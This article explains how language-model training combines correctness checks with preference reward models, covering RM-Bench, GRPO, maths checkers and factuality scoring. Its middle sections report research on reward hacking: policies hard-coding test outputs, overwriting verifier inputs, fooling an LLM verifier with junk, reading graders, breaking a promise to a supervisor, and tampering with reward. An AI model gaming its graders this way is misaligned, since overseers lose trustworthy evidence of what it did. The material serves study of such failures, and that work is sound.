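# Combining correctness checks with preference scores for presentation in language-model training

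## Why score correctness and presentation separately?

A language model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, by predicting the next word across a very large body of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward answers more likely. Some rewards measure whether an answer is right, for instance by running a program against tests. Others estimate how much people would like the answer. Developers use both, and how best to combine them is an open research question.

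*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for the models that score answers, gives two example answers to a user who asks what happened to Schrödinger's cat. Answer A correctly explains in one plain sentence that the cat, sealed in a box with a radioactive atom, illustrates quantum superposition because it counts as both alive and dead until someone looks. Answer B uses the same sentence but replaces "superposition" with "entanglement" and adds a closing clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics. B is fuller but wrong, because entanglement links the states of two particles, which is not what the thought experiment is about.

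Now an annotator has to say which answer she prefers. She may pick B because she liked the extra clause or because she believed that entanglement was the correct term. She may pick A because she caught the error or because she just likes short answers. The dataset records only which answer she preferred, so no later step of training can recover her reason from that label.

### From comparisons to a score

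A reward model is a model that developers train on many such comparisons, so that it can score new answers without a human present. It is usually a language model whose last layer outputs one number instead of a next word. The standard training method rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write $R(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $y_c$ for the answer the annotator chose and $y_r$ for the one she rejected. The model assumes that

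$$P(y_c \text{ beats } y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(R(x,y_c) - R(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

and training minimises the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(R(x,y_c) - R(x,y_r)\big)$$

over the dataset. Equal scores mean a probability of one half. The further the chosen answer's score rises above the other, the closer the probability comes to one and the loss to zero. Only the gap between the scores matters, so a score of 4.5 means nothing by itself.

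This loss doesn't account for why an annotator chose an answer. Suppose a simple reward model adds two features, $R = a \cdot \text{correctness} + b \cdot \text{style}$. If the better-looking answer is also the correct one in every training pair, raising either $a$ or $b$ lowers the loss, and the data give no reason to prefer one over the other. To separate the two weights, the training data must include other kinds of pairs, such as two answers in the same style, one of them wrong, or a plain correct answer and a polished wrong one. These pairs help only if the annotators notice the error. Real reward models have thousands of internal features, but they have the same problem.

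The answers about the cat are an example of this. Liu, Yao and colleagues scored them with URM-LLaMa-3-8B, a reward model with eight billion parameters. The correct answer got 4.48. Changing one word to make it wrong lowered the score by only 0.01, to 4.47, and adding a clause to that wrong answer raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66. If these are read as Bradley–Terry scores, the chance that a person would prefer the longer wrong answer to the correct one is about 54.5%.

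### RLHF, RLVR and GRPO

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to raise a reward model's score. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, divides it into three steps. Developers train a language model that can follow a user's questions, then collect human comparisons and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. In symbols, with $\pi_\theta$ for the language model (the policy, in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning), the last step seeks

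$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \big[ r(x,y) \big]$$

where $r$ is the reward model. Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style. One of his illustrations is the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". A base model without post-training, Llama 3.1 405B, continues with "George W. Bush" and then drifts into a string of loosely related web text. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through post-training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops. Both have the fact, and what differs is the presentation. Lambert also warns that the reward model is at best a proxy for the real objective, which leaves the method prone to over-optimisation.

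Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward $r(x,y)$ with a verifier, a procedure that accepts or rejects an answer (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025, *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*). In the simplest case the verifier is the indicator $\mathbb{1}\{y = y^*\}$, which equals 1 if the answer matches the known solution $y^*$ and 0 otherwise. For code, the verifier can be a suite of unit tests. The model usually writes out a chain of reasoning first, and the reward depends on the final answer.

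Such a verifier gives a clear solution and an almost unreadable one the same reward of 1 if the final number is right, so the reward does not encourage good writing. The skills learned this way also don't reliably carry over to other tasks. Bhaskar and colleagues found that open reasoning models with maths-focused RLVR training scored below ordinary instruction-tuned models on WildBench, a benchmark of varied requests from real users.

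Both methods need an algorithm that turns rewards into changes to the policy. A common one is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 in *DeepSeekMath*. The policy samples a group of $G$ answers to one prompt, and each answer $i$ receives a reward $r_i$. GRPO then computes the answer's advantage, which is its distance from the group's average $\bar r$ in units of the group's standard deviation $d_r$:

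$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{d_r}, \qquad \bar r = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j, \qquad d_r = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} (r_j - \bar r)^2}$$

The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, while limiting how far one step can move the policy. If every answer in the group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

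Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards, so a slight preference can affect training as much as a clear failure. For the three answers about the cat, treated as one group, the table gives the reward model's actual scores, the results a correctness check would return, and the advantages the formula produces from each.

| Answer | Reward model score | Advantage from that score | Correctness check | Advantage from the check |
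|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 4.48 | −0.65 | 1 | +1.41 |
| Wrong, short | 4.47 | −0.76 | 0 | −0.71 |
| Wrong, longer | 4.66 | +1.41 | 0 | −0.71 |

If only the reward model scored the answers, GRPO would reinforce the longer wrong answer as strongly as it would reinforce the right one using the correctness check. Real groups are larger and the figures would differ, but the small size of the reward model's error, 0.18 points, would not prevent this.

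### How far reward models confuse the two

Liu, Yao and colleagues built RM-Bench to measure how common the problem is. For the chat part, they took factual questions from AlpacaEval, an existing set of chat prompts. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a correct answer to each question, then used a long prompt full of worked examples to get a language model to insert a factual error. Human annotators confirmed that the correct answers were correct and that the others contained errors. The paper's text reports 183 remaining questions, but its table of statistics lists 129.

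Each answer, right or wrong, comes in three styles: a concise version of about 40 tokens (words or pieces of words), a detailed version in plain text, and a detailed version with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. Pairing each right version with each wrong one gives nine comparisons per question. In the "easy" comparisons the right answer has the richer style, in the "normal" ones the styles match, and in the "hard" ones the wrong answer has the richer style. A reward model whose scores depended only on content would be about equally accurate on all three kinds. If its scores depended only on how rich the style was, it would get every easy comparison right and every hard one wrong.

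Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the best overall average in the study, scored 94.7% on easy chat comparisons, 80.0% on normal ones and 33.9% on hard ones. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, February 2025) has a similar table for six conventional reward models, which got 72.6 to 82.7% of the normal chat comparisons right and 19.9 to 35.1% of the hard ones. Random guessing would get 50%. Larger models were not always better on the hard comparisons, where one with 70 billion parameters scored 25.1% and one with eight billion scored 31.8%.

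Scores that far below 50% cannot be explained by an inability to detect correctness, which would produce scores near 50%. These reward models usually ranked the right answer first when the two answers were similar in style, so they could detect correctness to some extent. When the wrong answer had the richer style, they ranked it first 65 to 80% of the time.

Seven of the 36 models in RM-Bench's chat results beat 50% on the hard comparisons. But four of those seven did better on the hard comparisons than on the easy ones; SteerLM-70B, for example, scored 68.9% on hard and 41.4% on easy. This suggests a style bias in the opposite direction, towards short, plain answers, which helps on the hard comparisons. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that existing bias corrections also raised accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons and lowered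 it on the easy ones.

The models in Peng and colleagues' table date from 2024, and the best open reward models have improved much since then. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that its two strongest models scored 86.5% and 93.5% on hard, against 97.0% and 97.6% on easy. The other six models in the series scored 54.8% to 70.1% on hard. These figures are the developer's own and cover code, maths and safety as well as chat, so they are not directly comparable with the chat-only numbers above. One of the two strongest models led the leaderboard of another benchmark, RewardBench 2, when *One Bias After Another* (2026) examined it.

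The Skywork team reached these scores by keeping the plain Bradley–Terry loss and changing the data, training on 26 million curated pairs. Annotators had to use a search engine for tasks that involved fact-checking and have code executed before judging its correctness. In a small comparison, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points, while labels from annotators who followed the full protocol raised it by 3.2. The labels were still preferences, but annotators had done a good deal of verification to produce them. The resulting score therefore still measures correctness and presentation together, though more accurately than before.

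Older and smaller reward models are still in use, and style still sways them easily. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models in September 2026, four of them from 2024 and the fifth a small member of the Skywork-V2 series. They scored 44.6 to 60.0% on RM-Bench's hard comparisons across all domains, and 20.3 to 50.7% on pairs from a public chatbot arena where style favored the response the human voter rejected. The small Skywork model scored 60.0% on the first test but 22.9% on the second, so its tolerable result on RM-Bench did not carry over.

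In the same study, Liu, Miao and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small language model, against one of the 2024 reward models. Its average answer grew from 274 to 331 words. Claude Sonnet 5, as an outside judge, rated the answers' quality at 4.24 out of 10 before training and 4.29 after, while its measure of unnecessary verbosity rose from 0.53 to 0.74. The researchers then edited the reward model's last layer to weaken its dependence on surface attributes such as length, and repeated the training. This time answers averaged 285 words and the quality rating was 4.53. With a second policy, from the Llama family, the edit shortened answers but left quality unchanged. The experiment is good evidence that a reward model's bias toward length carries over to the policy, but weak evidence about correctness, because the ratings are one model's opinion and facts were not checked separately.

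### The proposal and its two difficulties

If one preference label mixes correctness and presentation, an obvious response is to measure them separately. A verifier, a fact check or a list of written criteria can score correctness, while preferences score presentation, which includes clarity, tone, length and layout. A polished explanation doesn't change whether the code passes a unit test, and people who can't check the physics in two explanations can still say which was easier to follow. Peng and colleagues took a step in this direction with RewardAgent, which adds correctness checks to an ordinary reward model's score.

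An ordinary reward model measures correctness as well as presentation, though, and whether anyone can build one that measures only presentation is a separate question. The Skywork-V2 models show how strongly a "preference" score can reflect correctness. When an experiment combines a verifier with a reward model and the result improves, the gain may come from better presentation or from a second, softer judgement of correctness. Readers need to know what the preference score measured before drawing a conclusion.

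The first practical difficulty is how to combine the scores. A verifier returns 0 or 1, while a reward model's scores have no fixed unit. In the cat example, adding the two scores gives the right answer 5.48 and the wrong answer 4.66. If the reward model had scored the longer, wrong answer more than one point above the right one, the wrong answer would have had the higher total despite failing the check. A trainer can rescale the scores, weight them, or count presentation only for answers that pass the check, and each choice changes which answers GRPO reinforces.

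The second difficulty is that some tasks have no correctness check. A letter of condolence has no answer key, and a search could confirm some of the facts in advice on whether to leave a job, but not the recommendation itself. For such tasks, the preference score may be the only reward available, and it then has to be used to assess content as well as presentation.

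## Which answers can a program check, and how well?

A program can check an answer when someone can specify in advance what a right answer must do or equal. This covers many programming tasks, maths problems with a definite final answer, and explicit requirements on form, such as a word limit. But the program usually tests something narrower than what the user wanted, and training rewards the policy only for what the program tests.

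### Unit tests

Suppose a prompt asks for a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The training system extracts the code from the model's answer and runs it in an isolated environment with a time limit. It calls the function on lists with known medians and checks the results. In a strict setup, the reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

One simple attempt at computing the median sorts the list and returns the element at position `len(xs) // 2`, counting from zero. It correctly returns 2 for [3, 1, 2] and 7 for [9, 5, 7, 1, 8], but it returns 3 for [1, 2, 3, 4], whose median is 2.5. If no test uses a list with an even number of elements, this wrong function earns the full reward. Passing the tests proves that the code gave the expected outputs on the tested inputs in the time allowed. It does not prove that the code works on other inputs, that it is secure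 or readable, or that the model's explanation of it is true.

Tests can also reject code that works, for example by requiring a particular error message that the task description didn't specify. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs that 93 Python developers had screened. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had picked problems that models often failed, so the rate for the whole benchmark is presumably lower.

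### Maths answer checkers

A maths checker needs a reference answer, and the model is usually prompted to put its final answer in a marked place, such as a box. In the typical procedure, described in *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025), the checker parses that answer into a symbolic expression, simplifies it and tests whether it is equivalent to the reference. If the reference is 1/2, then 0.5 and 2/4 should both pass. A pass proves only that the final expression equals the reference. The working could still contain a lucky guess or two errors that cancel out, and the reference itself could be wrong.

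Most mistakes by rule-based checkers come from failing to recognise an equivalent answer. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 8,000 answers to problems from four maths training sets and had GPT-4o label each as right or wrong, after confirming on a sample that its labels agreed closely with human ones. They then ran three popular rule-based checkers on the answers from one strong open model. The answers a checker accepted were right more than 99% of the time, but the checkers accepted only 86% of the right answers on average, and 78% on a particularly hard set. Hand-written rules can fail to match 0.5π with 90°, or "3 hours" with "180 minutes".

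Huang and colleagues also found that the checkers missed more right answers from stronger models, which they attribute to complex problems that only those models can solve. On general science questions, the share of right answers recognised fell below 60%.

### Scripts for stated constraints

Other prompts contain requirements that a short script can test. If a user asks for an explanation of tides in at most 100 words, in two paragraphs, without the word "gravity", the script counts the words, counts the blocks of text between blank lines and searches for the forbidden word. Similar scripts test whether an output is valid JSON (a standard data format) or is in capital letters. For its open model Olmo 3, the Allen Institute for AI published reinforcement-learning datasets for instruction following, maths and code.

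A pass proves that the text meets the constraint as the programmer coded it. The word "tide" repeated 80 times, with a blank line in the middle, would pass all the checks above. Borderline cases depend on the programmer's choices, such as whether a hyphenated word counts as one word or two and whether "gravitational" breaks the rule.

A program can measure some parts of presentation, such as length and layout, exactly and without preference data. It can do so only when someone has stated the requirement and the program can check it by counting. Users also want clear answers, but they rarely ask for clarity, and a program can't measure it by counting.

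### Precision and recall on hard cases

Three rates describe a checker's errors:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{right answers accepted}}{\text{all right answers}}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{right answers accepted}}{\text{all answers accepted}}$$

$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers accepted}}{\text{all wrong answers}}$$

Tao and colleagues compared checkers on a benchmark of 250 maths problems that are hard to verify. Half are competition problems, mostly from Olympiads, whose complicated answer formats tend to cause false rejections. The other half are problems that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, solved less than 5% of the time and that human experts also considered difficult. Three models answered each problem, which gave 750 answers. The published percentages imply that 386 were right and 364 wrong, and the table uses those totals to convert the percentages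 to counts.

| Checker | Right answers accepted, of 386 (recall) | Wrong answers accepted, of 364 (false positive rate) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rules (`math_reward`) | 39 (10.1%) | 1 (0.3%) | 97.5% |
| Rules with algebra (`math_verify` in the verl toolkit) | 264 (68.4%) | 0 (0.0%) | 100.0% |
| Rules with algebra (Math-Verify library) | 149 (38.6%) | 6 (1.6%) | 96.1% |
| Language model trained to verify (general-verifier) | 191 (49.5%) | 23 (6.3%) | 89.3% |
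| Maths reward model, score of at least 1 | 354 (91.7%) | 169 (46.4%) | 67.7% |
| Maths reward model, score of at least 3 | 325 (84.2%) | 122 (33.5%) | 72.7% |
| Maths reward model, score of at least 5 | 285 (73.8%) | 87 (23.9%) | 76.6% |
| Maths reward model, score of at least 7 | 241 (62.4%) | 66 (18.1%) | 78.5% |

The strict checker missed nine right answers in ten. The best rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers but missed almost a third of the right ones. The Math-Verify library did worse, partly because it could not handle answers that list the same items in a different order.

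The reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, gives a continuous score, so Tao and colleagues had to choose a threshold for accepting an answer. Raising the threshold from 1 to 7 cut the wrong answers accepted from 169 to 66, but it also reduced the right answers accepted by 113, leaving the model's recall below that of the best rule-based checker. Developers mostly train maths reward models on problems with checkable answers, so this score estimates correctness and gives little information about presentation. Tao and colleagues later combine it with a rule-based checker in one reward.

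These recall figures come from problems that the benchmark's makers chose because they are hard to verify. Huang and colleagues' figure of 86% is a better guide for ordinary maths training sets.

### What each error teaches the policy

If the checker accepts one answer in a GRPO group of eight, that answer has an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others −0.38, whether or not the checker is right. If four of the eight were right and the checker missed three, the update makes those three less likely, just as it does the wrong answers. Over many such updates, the policy shifts towards whatever notation the checker can parse. If all eight were wrong and the checker accepted one by mistake, the update reinforces that wrong answer along with whatever feature got it accepted.

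If the checker misses every right answer in a group, all the rewards are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. *Training Olmo 3 to Think and Code*, a blog post by one of that model's developers, describes how the team filtered data to avoid wasting computation on such groups. They generated eight answers to each problem and dropped the problem if six or more earned the full reward. They kept problems on which the model earned no reward, hoping it would solve some of them later in training. If the checker has low recall, the model may already solve some of those problems.

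If a checker's errors fell at random, right answers would earn an average reward equal to its recall and wrong answers would earn one equal to its false positive rate, so training would still favour right answers as long as recall was higher. The difference between the two rates is 0.68 for the best rule-based checker in the table, 0.45 for the reward model at its loosest threshold and only 0.10 for the strict checker, even though the strict checker accepted just one wrong answer.

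A checker's errors are systematic. If it accepts a wrong answer because of some quirk in it, it will probably accept the next answer with the same quirk, and each update makes the quirk more common. A checker that had a low false positive rate on answers from an untrained policy can therefore have a much higher one a few hundred training steps later.

### Language models as verifiers

A language model can recover correct answers that rules miss by comparing the final answer with the reference. Huang and colleagues used such a model only on answers the rules had rejected. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with seven billion parameters, using GRPO. Training with rules alone raised its average score on six maths benchmarks from 41.0% to 55.0%. When a small general-purpose model served as the second check, the average was 57.3% and training took about a quarter longer.

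*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also compared training with each kind of verifier and found that a strong model-based verifier matters most when the training answers are hard to verify.

Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the second-stage model to be a better verifier. On a fixed set of answers that the rules had rejected, its recall rose from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. In reinforcement learning, however, it did worse than the untuned version, and the best checkpoint of that run averaged only 55.6%. After about 450 training steps the reward jumped, but GPT-4o's independent scores for the same policy's answers did not rise with it and later fell steeply. The policy had learned to produce a single character such as "{", or a long run of meaningless text, which the verifier accepted as a correct answer.

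To see how widespread the weakness was, the researchers created 13 kinds of fake answer for 471 problems and tested them on a range of verifiers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model prompted to act as a judge, accepted 61.6% of the fakes that offered an explanation instead of an answer. Larger general models did much better. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.2% of fakes on average, but a maths-specialised model of the same size accepted 12.0%.

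The most robust verifiers were two xVerify models, which output a verdict without first writing out their reasoning. The larger one accepted at most about 1% of fake answers of the main kinds. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy against it, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's grading throughout. A fake answer can steer a verifier's written reasoning, which may explain the difference, though the xVerify models were also trained differently.

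The small general-purpose model that gave the 57.3% result accepted 23.6% of the fakes made of empty symbols. Its policy never exploited this weakness. Huang and colleagues suggest that the policy was too weak to find it. If so, a stronger policy might.

### Gaming the tests

A policy can pass unit tests without solving the task, even though no language model does the grading. The simplest method is to hard-code the answers. If the tests for the median function use only five lists, a program can pass by storing the median of each one. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark that modifies existing programming problems to make such cheating possible, found models that hard-coded answers.

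*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) found the same behaviour outside ordinary coding, in tasks where a model must infer a logical rule from examples. Models trained with RLVR stopped looking for the rule and instead listed the correct label for each example. The verifier checked only whether the labels were correct, so listing them received the same reward as finding the rule.

A policy can also interfere with the testing itself. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a collection of coding problems with 26 kinds of deliberately exploitable verifier. One verifier computes the expected outputs from the same input objects it passes to the submitted code. The code can overwrite those inputs with a case it can answer correctly, and the verifier then computes the expected output from the altered input.

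*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, provides the best measurements from a production-scale training run. It examined intermediate checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. On evaluations designed to elicit such behaviour, the checkpoints searched for or read the grader in up to a third of samples. In 39 to 42% of transcripts, the final action targeted the grader. Because these tests placed a tempting grader in view, the rates do not estimate how often the model cheated in training.

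Released models also game tests. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden test suite. Its detected cheating rate was the highest METR had recorded for a public model on that test setup. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 frontier models multi-step tasks with shortcuts available, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the scoring function. He found that in 72% of the episodes where a model gamed the task, its written reasoning included an explicit rationale (quoted in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026*, 2026).

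Developers can keep some tests out of the reward and see whether the solutions also pass those. *EvilGenie* combined such held-out tests with LLM judges, detection of edits to the test files, and human review. The best automated method depended on whether the aim was to limit scoring errors or to find every instance of cheating.

### Does training on verifiers make models care about the grader?

A model that hard-codes answers may only have learned a narrow trick. Højmark and colleagues wanted to know whether it can also learn what they call reward-seeking, a broader tendency to act on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, even when the user or developer wants something else. Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave the same whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

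Their method is to change the model's beliefs and see whether its behaviour follows. They write thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos, which describe a world where the grader prefers one thing and another authority prefers the opposite. They fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on a set with the preferences swapped. Let $f$ be a behaviour, $G$ the grader, $D$ the other authority and $R$ the rate at which the model shows $f$. The measure is

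$$\text{gap} = R(G \text{ prefers } f,\; D \text{ opposes } f) - R(G \text{ opposes } f,\; D \text{ prefers } f)$$

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference. The second authority is needed because a model that learned only that graders like list comprehensions, a compact Python notation, might generalize that preference to users.

In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but its task turns out to require the tool. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty, and 9% of the time when the roles were swapped. For an earlier checkpoint the rates were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78 over the run. Each rate is based on about 300 samples. The late checkpoint's rate was already close to 87% before it had seen any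 documents, so most of the gap came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty.

Averaged over 14 evaluations of harmless coding-style choices, the gap in the grader's favour also trended upward during training, while gaps between pairs of other authorities changed comparatively little. To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified the authority each version was trained to please.

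The study followed one training run, and the trend was stronger on some evaluations than on others. It also did not vary verifier quality, so it can't show whether better tests would have prevented the effect.

Anthropic's *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (2026) studied bad verifiers by training a large Claude model on 80 production environments the company knew were hackable. In simulated evaluations, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks and tampered with its reward. The blog essay *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* adds that the model did no worse than the ordinary model on alignment tasks without grading, and that it still refused harmful requests unless the researchers both told it that it would be graded and made a grader visible.

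One attempt to reproduce the o3 result on another model failed. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method in December 2026 to Olmo 3, whose developers have published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. It was one person's very small project during a training course (ARENA 9.0), written up in a six-minute blog post. vigji has released the code, the documents and every evaluation output, so others can check the result. It is some evidence that RLVR does not always produce reward-seeking, but only weak evidence against the o3 finding, because Olmo 3 is a different model with a different training run, and because a null result can also mean that the model did not adopt the new beliefs. Højmark and colleagues found that their own models often failed to recall the implanted beliefs in some environments.

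*Tracing Eval Awareness Emergence Through Training of Olmo 3* cites a related result from Goodfire, an interpretability company, and the UK's AI Security Institute. They compared two Olmo models that differ only in about three extra weeks of RLVR, and the model with more training was roughly twice as likely to state that it might be under test. This does not contradict the failed replication, because a model can recognize a test without siding with the grader.

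## How can factual claims in prose be checked during training?

Researchers check factual claims in prose by using a language model and a search engine to verify each statement separately. A biography of a little-known painter, for example, may contain forty statements, some right and some wrong, and there is no unit test or single correct text to check it against. Training also requires verdicts on thousands of answers, too many to look up by hand. The automated verdicts are noisier than those of a maths checker, and a policy can raise its score by saying less, staying vague or changing the subject.

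### From an answer to a score

The usual procedure comes from FActScore, a method for evaluating biographies that Sewon Min and colleagues published in 2023. Suppose a model writes, "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She won two Nobel Prizes and was the most inspiring scientist of her time."

1. A language model splits the answer into atomic claims, which each contain one piece of information, such as "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" and "Marie Curie was born in 1867". VeriScore, a 2024 successor that several later training studies use, extracts only claims that evidence could settle, so it should leave out "most inspiring".
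2. A search for each claim returns passages that may bear on it. FActScore searches Wikipedia and VeriScore searches the web.
3. A language model reads the claim next to the passages and decides whether they support it.
4. A formula turns the verdicts into one number. The simplest is precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports.

Even the first step, extracting claims from the text, is unreliable. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) scored the same answers twice with VeriScore and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers. Two of the researchers read 300 extracted claims, and both judged that 24 were not claims.

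FLAME, a 2024 method, used such scores in training to counter the loss of factuality that ordinary preference training had caused. It sampled several of the model's own answers to each factual question, ranked them by precision, and trained the model on pairs of a better and a worse answer. This is offline training, because the answers stay fixed while the model changes.

Amatya and colleagues retrained FLAME at its original size of 70 billion parameters, with substitutes for reward models that its developers had not released. Ordinary preference training lowered the FActScore on biographies from 53.9 to 51.6, while FLAME's version lowered it only from 54.6 to 54.2. FLAME therefore helped mostly by avoiding the loss of factual accuracy that ordinary preference training caused. The results did not support the original claim that FLAME does not reduce helpfulness. A judge preferred FLAME's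 answers to those of the ordinarily trained model 37.7% of the time, compared with the published figure of 51.2%.

### Why precision alone favours saying little

An answer's precision is $S/T$, where $T is the number of claims it makes and $S$ is the number that the evidence supports. Suppose answer A makes ten claims, eight of them supported, and answer B makes two, both supported. A has four times as many supported claims, but its precision is 0.8 and B's is 1.0. If these two answers form a GRPO group with precision as the reward, A's advantage is −1 and B's is +1.

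Suppose a model is rewarded for precision, and $S$ of the $T$ claims in its answer are supported. Adding a claim with probability $p$ of being supported changes the expected precision from $S/T$ to $(S+p)/(T+1)$, which is an improvement only if $p > S/T$. If precision is already perfect, another claim can't raise it, and lowers it in expectation unless the claim is certain to be supported.

Other formulas rank the two answers differently:

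| Reward | A: 8 of 10 | B: 2 of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, $S/T$ | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Smoothed precision, $S/(T+1)$ | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| F1 with $K=20$ | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| Supported claims minus 0.5 per claim | 3 | 1 |
| All or nothing | 0 | 1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and a stand-in for recall, $\min(1, S/K)$, where $S$ is the number of supported claims in the answer and $K$ is the number that a full answer should contain. The true number is unknown, so researchers usually set $K$ to the median number of claims in a pool of answers.

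The fourth formula comes from *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), which subtracts a fixed penalty $\epsilon$ for every claim. A claim with probability $p$ of being right then adds $p-\epsilon$ on average, so it is worth making if $p$ exceeds $\epsilon$. With an illustrative penalty of 0.5, A wins by a wide margin, and it would win at any penalty below 0.75. The whole answer receives −1 if its format is wrong or if its scores for relevance, verifiability and faithfulness fall below set thresholds.

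The last row assumes that a source contradicts A's two unsupported claims. The two main training studies of 2025 used the second and the last formulas.

### Precision, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in the Meta study *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before answering factual questions. In early experiments, they found that an answer could be detailed and precise but nearly useless, a problem that counting claims does not solve. When asked who Leon Wildes is, the model replied that he is an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

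Their reward therefore has three terms:

$$R = \frac{S}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu \cdot \mathbb{1}\{\text{a judge prefers this answer to a reference answer}\}$$

An answer in the wrong format gets −1. The judge is the original, untrained Llama model, which writes its own answer to the question and then picks the better of the two. The researchers use it to track relevance and general quality, so it does not measure presentation alone.

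Training began with supervised learning on 3,000 synthetic questions. The model wrote ten answers to each question and learned from the one with the highest precision. GRPO followed on about 4,000 more questions, with four answers each. The variant used subtracts the group's average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. The table gives averages over six benchmarks of long factual answers. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

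| Reward terms | $\lambda$ | $\mu$ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
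| All three, more detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model with the best precision had the worst win rate. The Meta team found that its answers included general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. Adding the judge to that model's reward lowered its precision by about seven points and brought its win rate back above 50%.

The study's main model has $\lambda = 0$, so its reward has no separate term for detail. Its answers still gained supported claims, as did those of the model trained on precision alone. A likely reason is the "+1" in the denominator. Amatya and colleagues point out that at a fixed precision the smoothed formula rises with the number of claims. By the same algebra as before, another claim raises the expected reward if $p > S/(T+1)$. Since $S/(T+1)$ is always below 1, a claim that is certain to pass always raises the reward,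 and facts about immigration law are nearly certain to pass.

Offline training on preference pairs reached nearly the same precision, 67.8%, but a win rate of only 37.8%. The comparison with online GRPO does not isolate the effect of training online, because the method for building the pairs used only precision and length, with no judge of relevance.

The researchers used VeriScore for both the training reward and the test results, but ran it with different language models for the two. No people checked the answers.

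### Rejecting an answer for one contradiction

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, dropped the counting altogether. Their verifier, Qwen3-32B, reads the whole answer next to the retrieved passages and looks for contradictions. The reward is 1 if it finds none and 0 if it finds any. They trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B with GRPO on real user questions and compared the result with a graded reward based on VeriScore. For the 8B model they report:

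| Measure | Before training | Graded reward | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims in long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Wrong answers to short questions | 60.6% | 42.3% | 27.6% |
| AlpacaEval (open-ended requests) | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Arena-Hard (difficult requests) | 18.7 | 14.9 | 17.9 |
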